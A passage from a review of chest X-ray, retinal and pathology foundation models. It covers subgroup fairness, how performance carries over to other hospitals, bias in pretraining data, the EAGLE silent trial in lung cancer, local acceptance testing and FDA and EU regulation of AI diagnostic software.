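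Later measurements support this. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on RAD-DINO's embeddings and identified sex with an AUC of 0.997 and race with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89. These AUCs don't measure whether a diagnostic classifier performs worse for some groups than for others.

### A higher average or a smaller gap

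Pretraining can improve a classifier's performance for most patient groups without narrowing the gap between them. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), pretraining on synthetic radiographs raised the AUC for seven of eight groups defined by sex and race on MIMIC-CXR, but the gap between groups was 0.149 both before and after.

A model can have a larger gap between groups and still give better results for the worst-served group. In *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2026) pretrained an encoder called RayDINO on about 840,000 unlabelled chest radiographs. They froze it, trained small classifiers on patients of one sex, and tested them on patients of each sex. Training on the other sex significantly lowered RayDINO's scores in all four comparisons.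 For two rival encoders pretrained with labels, the drop was significant in three and two of the four comparisons, respectively.

Yet on male patients, RayDINO with a classifier trained only on women beat the better rival trained on men by 0.008 in AUC. On female patients, RayDINO with a classifier trained only on men beat the better rival trained on women by 0.009. A hospital that cares about the accuracy each patient receives should prefer RayDINO, but one that must show equal performance across groups may not. The paper's claim that RayDINO mitigates bias holds only in the sense that patients receive more accurate results, not in the sense of equal performance. Self-supervision may not explain all of the improvement, since RayDINO has 307 million weights and the larger rival has 91 million.

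By contrast, DINOv2 had no significant differences between groups on CheXpert in *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025), but it had the lowest median score of the encoders tested. MedCLIP, which transferred well to children, had the widest gaps by gender and age among the image-text models in *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025). After fine-tuning, its F1 scores differed by 12.6 points between men and women.

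*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists with CheXzero, a model trained on radiographs and their reports without separate diagnostic labels. CheXzero detected several findings about as well as the radiologists, but the share of cases it missed varied more between demographic groups than the share they missed. The comparison by race used only 666 Stanford images. If these resemble the full collection, about 36 came from Black patients, and fewer still showed any given disease, so the size of the difference by race is very uncertain.

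Evidence on skin is thinner. REMEDIS reported more even results by age and sex but did not examine skin colour.

### Whether fairness carries over to another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether a model that treats groups equally at one hospital does so elsewhere. They trained 3,456 networks on Boston radiographs from MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other collections. They defined the fairness gap for diseases as the difference between two groups in the share of cases missed, and for "no finding" as the difference in the share of sick patients whom the model called healthy.

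Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Several methods designed to remove demographic shortcuts closed much of the gap in Boston with little loss of AUC. For the "no finding" label, however, calibration differed more between groups in the fairer models.

The improvement often did not hold outside Boston. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic, and for each one correlated the networks' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. For pleural effusion and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest networks in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five combinations and positive but below 0.5 for three more. But the networks' ranking by overall AUC carried over well in every case.

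Their worked example shows how a gap can appear. A network trained at Stanford to recognise radiographs with no finding wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate there, with a difference of −0.1 points. In Boston the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Apart from rounding,

*gap* in Boston = *gap* at Stanford + rise for women − rise for men,

and the result was a gap of 3.2 points. Equalising the groups at Stanford could not have prevented this, because the two groups reacted differently to the move.

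Yang and colleagues found that choosing the network whose embeddings contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race gave smaller fairness gaps, on average over 42 external settings, than choosing the network that was fairest in Boston. The published *p*-values, as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, compare resampled averages and greatly overstate the strength of the evidence from 42 overlapping settings.

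Gupta and colleagues seem to contradict the advice. RAD-DINO's early layers encoded race most weakly but produced some of the largest differences between groups. Part of the disagreement may come from the studies' different measures. In PadChest, the odds of an enlarged heart are about seven times as high for older patients as for younger ones. A classifier that infers age from the image and uses this fact would add about 2 to every older patient's log-odds. Each group's AUC, which Gupta and colleagues measured, would stay the same, as it would under a uniform shift from a new scanner. But with one threshold for everybody, the classifier would miss more of the younger patients with enlarged hearts, the kind of gap Yang and colleagues measured.

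The networks in this study started from ImageNet weights and learned from labels, so the study does not show whether self-supervised pretraining makes fairness carry over better to other hospitals. It does show that a subgroup test at the developer's own hospital is poor evidence of fairness at any other, whichever encoder the developer used.

### Groups missing from the unlabelled images

An unlabelled collection can be unbalanced without anyone noticing, because researchers can use it without checking who the patients are. A small group of patients, like a rare disease, then has little influence on pretraining. Suppose 1.5% of the images come from people under 40. A feature that reduces the loss on those images by 0.5 lowers the average loss by 0.0075, while a feature that reduces the loss on all the other images by only 0.01 lowers the average by almost 0.01. If the embedding can hold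 only one of these features, training favours the second.

Every classifier built on that encoder then starts with the same weakness. A hospital that trains a linear probe on a perfectly balanced set of labels could still get poor results for young patients. Fine-tuning the encoder might fix this if there are enough labelled images of young patients.

In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used identical methods to pretrain one encoder on 904,170 retinal photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and another on the same number from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. They then fitted both to the same labelled London images. The table shows the age mix of the unlabelled images and the difference in AUC for detecting diabetic retinopathy with a linear probe.

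| Patient's age | Share of London images | Share of Shanghai images | Shanghai encoder's AUC minus London encoder's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% | +0.073 |
| 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% | Similar |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% | −0.047 |

Each encoder did better on the age group that supplied more of its pretraining images, and the pattern also appeared after full fine-tuning. The two encoders did not differ significantly in overall performance on this task, so a test that didn't separate results by age group would not have revealed the pattern.

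Zhou and colleagues found no link between the ethnic or sex mix of the unlabelled images and later performance. In one test of diabetic macular oedema, the encoder pretrained on images from Shanghai, where all the patients were Chinese, outperformed the London encoder on White patients by 0.111. Zhou and colleagues suggest that age changes the retina more visibly than sex or ethnicity does. The shape of the blood vessels differed between age groups, even among Asian women, but did not differ significantly between ethnic groups.

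The two collections also differ in cameras and disease rates, so age may not explain the whole difference. Stronger evidence for the effect of age comes from a third encoder, which the researchers pretrained on 604,170 London photographs and 300,000 synthetic ones that imitated the retinas of people under 40. Its overall performance was about the same as the original London encoder's, but it detected diabetic retinopathy significantly better in young patients. The significance tests compare repeated training runs, so they don't account for the uncertainty from the limited number of young patients.

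*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its experiments, pretraining on synthetic images that copied the real mix of patients passed on the bias in that mix. Pretraining on a balanced mix did better at every size of real training set tested.

Public chest X-ray collections have a much larger gap, because they include very few children. Yang, Liu and colleagues counted about 11,000 images of patients aged 18 or under among some 853,000 (1.3%) in the four collections that supplied RayDINO's pretraining images, and none in MIMIC-CXR. No study has yet done the equivalent of Zhou and colleagues' retinal work with children's chest images.

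A classifier may score lower on a small patient group for reasons other than under-representation. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports scores about 5% lower for patients in their twenties and thirties, the two smallest age groups in its data. But the score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when a disease is rarer, even if the classifier ranks patients equally well. Younger patients usually have less disease, which could explain their lower scores.

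It is also unclear how much of the damage the labelled set can repair. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues fine-tuned EVA-X, a self-supervised chest encoder, to detect enlarged hearts in PadChest using only younger patients, only older ones, or both. With 100 positive images, both single-age sets beat the mixed one, by 0.058 and 0.105 in average precision. With 500, neither had a significant advantage. It would be odd if training on either age group alone worked better than training on a mixture of the two. The confidence intervals account only for the choice of test patients, so an unlucky draw of 100 mixed-age images could explain the result.

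## Clinical use, monitoring and regulation

Developers can compare many models on archived images before choosing one. In a silent trial, the software processes new patients' images as they arrive, but clinicians do not act on its results. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues ran such a trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York (*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer*, 2025). Their classifier, EAGLE, predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung cancer has an EGFR mutation, which determines the first drug the patient should receive.

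### A silent trial in lung cancer

The hospital already runs a rapid genetic test for EGFR while it waits two to three weeks for full sequencing. The rapid test uses up tissue, and in up to a quarter of cases too little is left for sequencing. Campanella and colleagues built EAGLE to make some of the rapid tests unnecessary. They started from Prov-GigaPath, a public pathology encoder, fine-tuned the whole network on 5,174 of the hospital's slides, and then tested it on archived images.

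| Source of test images | Images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering (internal) | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| Mount Sinai, on three scanners | 241 to 294 per scanner | 0.870 to 0.884 |
| TCGA | 519 | 0.860 |
| Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| Gothenburg | 95 | 0.772 |

EAGLE's pooled external AUC, 0.870, was higher than its internal AUC, but the sets contain different kinds of sample. The internal slides included metastases, on which its AUC was 0.75, while the TCGA and Gothenburg slides came from tumours surgically removed from the lung. On primary tumours, its internal AUC was 0.90, which is about 0.04 higher than on TCGA and 0.13 higher than in Gothenburg, though the 95 Gothenburg slides are too few for a precise estimate. Most Mount Sinai slides are also counted three times in the pooled figure, once per scanner.

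For the trial, the researchers first applied EAGLE to 374 recent primary tumour samples and chose two thresholds. Patients below the lower threshold count as negative and those above the upper one as positive; only patients between the two have a rapid test. From May to August 2024, the researchers ran EAGLE on 197 new samples with the thresholds fixed, and its AUC was 0.890.

The table shows results for three pairs of thresholds. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative answers that are correct, and positive predictive value (PPV) is the same for positive answers. The correct answers came from sequencing.

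| Thresholds | NPV, earlier samples | NPV, trial | PPV, trial | Rapid tests avoided in trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 and 0.999 | 0.954 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 18% |
| 0.023 and 0.997 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 0.984 | 37% |
| 0.038 and 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.963 | 0.984 | 43% |

The rapid test alone had an NPV of 0.954 and a PPV of 0.988 at this hospital, so avoiding up to 43% of the tests left accuracy about the same. A small loss of accuracy is still possible, because the 95% interval for the NPV in the last row runs from 0.930 to 0.992. The uncertainty of the PPV is unclear because the published table seems to repeat the NPV's intervals in the PPV column, giving a range of 0.941 to 0.993 for a PPV of 1.000.

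This is good evidence that a classifier built on a pretrained encoder can keep its accuracy on new patients at the hospital that trained it. It is weaker evidence for other hospitals, where Campanella and colleagues measured AUC but did not test the thresholds. Scores for 224 Mount Sinai slides correlated at 0.83 to 0.94 between scanners, but scores can correlate highly even if one scanner consistently gives higher or lower ones. If a new scanner lowered every log-odds score by 0.8, the last pair of thresholds would rule out patients with probabilities up to 0.081 on the old scanner, instead of 0.038.

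A different mix of patients would also change the predictive values. The rapid test's sensitivity of 0.918 and specificity of 0.993 imply that about 37% of the tested patients had an EGFR mutation. By Bayes' rule, the same test would have an NPV of 0.924 at a hospital where half the patients had a mutation and 0.986 at one where 15% did. A hospital that copied EAGLE's thresholds could therefore get a different NPV even if its slides looked identical.

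Campanella and colleagues attribute EAGLE's robustness to the foundation model. But they compare EAGLE with an older network that had an AUC of 0.826 on a smaller set of different patients, so the comparison does not show how much pretraining contributed.

### Barrett's oesophagus in 21 centres

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower gullet that can progress to dysplasia, in which the cells become abnormal, and then to cancer. Kazemi, Saueressig and colleagues (2026), in *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett’s esophagus pathology*, tested 19 pathology encoders on 3,528 biopsy slides from 790 patients at 21 German centres. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a small network to sort slides into normal tissue, Barrett's without dysplasia, Barrett's with dysplasia, and cancer.

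The biopsies came from 21 centres, but a single Munich laboratory processed all the tissue and scanned the slides on one type of scanner, so this was a narrower test of robustness than the number of centres suggests. Kazemi and colleagues randomly split the patients into training and test sets ten times and had no external test. The centres had also preserved the tissue in PAXgene instead of the usual formalin. To the researchers' knowledge, none of the encoders had been trained on such tissue, so the embeddings remained useful despite an unfamiliar preparation. However, the classifiers were trained on PAXgene slides, and nobody has tested them on formalin slides.

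All 19 encoders did better than a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with AUCs of 0.882 to 0.901 against 0.811. Three of them have only 22 million weights each, yet scored 0.892 or 0.893, close to the 0.901 of Virchow, which has 632 million.

The average scores obscure a serious weakness in recognising dysplasia, the finding that leads doctors to treat patients or examine them more often. In *Nineteen Foundation Models and Barrett's Esophagus* (Maier, 2026), even a combination of five of the best classifiers recognised only 52% of the slides with dysplasia. It labelled about a quarter of these slides "Barrett's without dysplasia" and a fifth "cancer". Only 145 slides showed dysplasia, or about 15 in each test set, and expert pathologists often disagree about it too.

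Maier also points out that the researchers chose the five classifiers using the same data they used to score the combination, so its AUC of 0.907 is probably too high. In a separate task, detecting cancer, the combination reached an accuracy of 95.9%, compared with 93.5% for calling every slide free of cancer.

### What is public about cleared products

In the United States, most diagnostic software reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In September 2026, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, one of the first chest radiograph products built on a foundation model. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), it marks four kinds of suspected abnormality:

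- nodules
- consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung
- abnormalities in the centre of the chest
- abnormalities around the lung, such as trapped air

The same model already runs in DeepHealth's European product, which analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year. DeepHealth describes it as having learned visual patterns from large volumes of chest radiographs, which could mean training with or without labels. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) does not name the pretraining method or give test results. The product's heavy use in Europe shows that hospitals have adopted it, but does not show how accurate it is at a hospital that supplied no training images.

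In January 2026, the FDA cleared qXR-Detect, chest radiograph software from the Indian company Qure.ai (FDA, 2026). Innolitics' *qXR-Detect* (2026), a consultancy's digest of the FDA record, lists about 2.5 million training radiographs from the United States, the European Union, India, Vietnam and Brazil. In a test on radiographs from 40 American states, the AUC for suspicious regions in the lung was 0.893 (interval 0.879 to 0.907). The test was geographically broad, but some of the training radiographs were also American, and the digest does not specify whether they came from the same hospitals as the test radiographs.

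Regulatory records rarely make the pretraining method clear. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) counted only two 510(k) summaries up to 1 May that used the term "foundation model", both for CT products from Aidoc. Other companies advertise foundation models but write only "deep learning" in their FDA documents. Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice, thinks they do this to make new products look more like existing ones. Its list of 14 likely foundation-model products is only a rough guide, since it includes Paige Prostate, which by its own account uses an older design.

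Two pathology products, ArteraAI Prostate and ArteraAI Breast, use self-supervised learning to extract features from slides. They then estimate how likely a known cancer is to spread, which is prognosis rather than diagnosis. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate* lists 10,009 patients for training and 886 for the main clinical test. In that test, the estimated ten-year risk of dying from prostate cancer was 10.2% in the high-risk group and 0.6% in the low-risk group. The product separates patients well by risk, but these figures do not compare its performance across hospitals or scanners.

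### Risks of a shared encoder

When many products use one encoder, they can all inherit the same flaw, such as a poor representation of children's chests. An encoder derived from another, as CONCHv1.5 was from UNI, may carry the original's flaws into more products.

A shared flaw also weakens a common safeguard, which is to check one product against another. Suppose two products each miss a proportion *p* of cancers, and their misses have a correlation *r*. The probability that both miss the same cancer is

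*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

If two products each miss 10% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same 1% of cancers. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both will miss the same 6.4%, so the second product will catch only about a third of the cancers that the first one missed.

Classifiers built on different encoders can still make the same errors. In the Barrett's study, kappa was 0.779 across all the classifiers and the reference diagnosis together, but no higher than 0.638 between any single classifier and the reference diagnosis. The classifiers therefore agreed with one another more than with the reference diagnosis, and tended to make the same mistakes. Some of this agreement probably comes from their shared training labels, and some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference diagnosis.

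Undisclosed pretraining data create a second risk. Kazemi and colleagues list the pretraining slides of Virchow2, UNI2-h, H-Optimus-0 and several other encoders as private. A company that builds a product on one of these encoders may be unable to check whether its test images were in the pretraining set. If they were, the test would be less external, even if the encoder saw the images without labels. Testing on images made after the encoder's release avoids this problem, as in EAGLE's silent trial, which used slides made after the researchers had finished the model.

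Updating an encoder can break every classifier that depends on it, even if the new encoder is better. A linear classifier computes the score *w* · *h* + *b*, and its weights *w* suit only the encoder that produced the embedding *h*. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first of which represents disease, and the classifier has *w* = (2, 0) and *b* = 0. A diseased patient with the embedding (1, 0) scores 2. If an update swaps the two numbers, the patient's embedding becomes (0, 1) and the score falls to 0. The swap doesn't change the distances between patients, so a robustness index based on neighbours would not detect it.

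When a developer updates a shared encoder, it has to retrain each classifier, choose new thresholds and repeat the tests. Aidoc's tools cover up to 11 conditions in one workflow, so if they share an encoder, one update could require 11 sets of tests. Any correction that a hospital had fitted to the old scores would also stop working. Qure.ai changed an encoder when it replaced the convolutional one in qXR-Detect with a vision transformer, and the FDA reviewed that version before clearing it.

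### A local acceptance test

A hospital can find many of these problems by testing the software on its own patients before relying on it. A careful test would run as follows:

1. Write down the intended use, the exact software version, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity, before seeing any results.
2. Collect recent consecutive cases, one per patient, covering every scanner and patient group that the software will serve.
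3. If the disease is rare, add known cases from the archive. Keep them separate, because only the consecutive cases show the local prevalence.
4. Obtain the correct diagnoses from biopsies, genetic tests or specialists who have not seen the software's answers.
5. Divide the patients at random into two sets. Use the first to check calibration and choose the threshold.
6. Fix the threshold and measure sensitivity and specificity on the second set, in total and for each scanner and patient group.
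7. Run the software silently on new patients for several weeks, through the same computer systems that it will use in practice.

Campanella and colleagues did much of this, and their tests led them to narrow EAGLE's intended use. On the samples they collected before the trial, its AUC was 0.896 for primary tumours but 0.74 for lymph node metastases and 0.71 for bone metastases, so they based the trial's results on primary tumours.

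Small test sets limit what step 6 can prove. Suppose the hospital requires 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 90%. The software passes if it misses none of 29 diseased patients, at most one of 46, or at most two of 61. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass the 29-patient test only 23% of the time and the 61-patient test 41% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need about 200 diseased patients. Smaller hospitals could pool their cases, provided they also looked at each site's results separately.

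Once the software is in use, the hospital has to watch for drift, which is a gradual or sudden change in the images, the patients or the software. The share of positive results is easy to track because the hospital can calculate it without knowing the diagnoses. If 10% of patients have cancer, the scanner in the earlier example, which lowers every log-odds score by 0.8, would reduce this share from 28% to 15%. With 400 patients a week, the weekly share has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so an alarm set three standard errors below the usual level, at about 21.6%, would almost certainly go off in the first week.

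The share of images a classifier marks as positive can change because more patients are ill, and it can stay the same if missed cases and false alarms rise together. Pathology laboratories can distinguish changes in patients from changes in the scanner or software by rescanning the same few dozen slides every month. If the scores change, the scanner or the software must be responsible. Radiology departments cannot ethically X-ray patients again for this purpose, but they can rerun stored images after a software update, which tests only the software.

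Measuring accuracy still requires diagnoses. This is straightforward for EGFR mutations, where sequencing results arrive after a median of 18 days. It is harder in cancer screening because patients with negative results usually have no biopsy. Specialists would have to read a random sample of the negative images, and the hospital would have to follow those patients to see whether cancer appeared later.

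### FDA rules on changes and monitoring

A company normally needs a new clearance to change a cleared product in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception, the predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

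Such a plan is well suited to adding scanners. Innolitics reports that ArteraAI Prostate's plan sets out how the company can assess additional scanners and add them to the permitted list. Replacing a shared encoder would be harder to plan for, because the company would have to define the change precisely and set the pass criteria for every affected finding in advance. Plans are still uncommon. Of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, 12 had records that mentioned a plan, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

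According to BioWorld, the FDA in April 2026 refused Harrison.ai's request to exempt some diagnostic software from review if its maker already had clearance for a similar product and a robust plan for monitoring it after sale. Such an exemption could have let a company add products built on an already cleared encoder without a separate review of each.

Rules on monitoring are weaker. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices, but a slow fall in sensitivity may never appear as an identifiable incident. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that companies plan how to monitor AI performance after sale. FDA guidance is not binding, although the agency can make monitoring a condition for a particular type of device.

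### European rules on accuracy and robustness

The Medical Device Regulation, one of two relevant European Union laws, has applied since May 2021. It requires software to perform reliably for its intended use, and manufacturers must collect data on it after sale. Most diagnostic software also needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before they go on the market.

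The AI Act of 2024 classes AI in devices that need such approval as high-risk and adds requirements for it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the product's life, and manufacturers must state the accuracy in the instructions. The article sets no minimum AUC and no limit on how much performance may drop at a new hospital. Article 10 requires training and test data to reflect the places and circumstances in which people will use the product. The Act's broad definition of training data seems to include an encoder's pretraining images.

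Article 25 of the EU AI Act could force manufacturers to learn more about the encoders they buy, because suppliers of components must agree in writing to give them the information they need to comply. However, the duty does not cover most components released under a free and open-source licence, and many developers start from publicly released encoders.

As adopted, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the requirements would not apply directly. Manufacturers therefore need to check the consolidated text to see which date and requirements apply to them.

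American and European rules require a company to show that its finished product works for its intended use. The company can describe the pretraining in its application, but regulators do not treat it as evidence of robustness. The FDA (2026) cleared ArteraAI Breast in May with an authorised change plan. Although the product's features come from self-supervised learning, the FDA summary lists only two scanners for use with it, the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner and the Leica Aperio GT450 DX.
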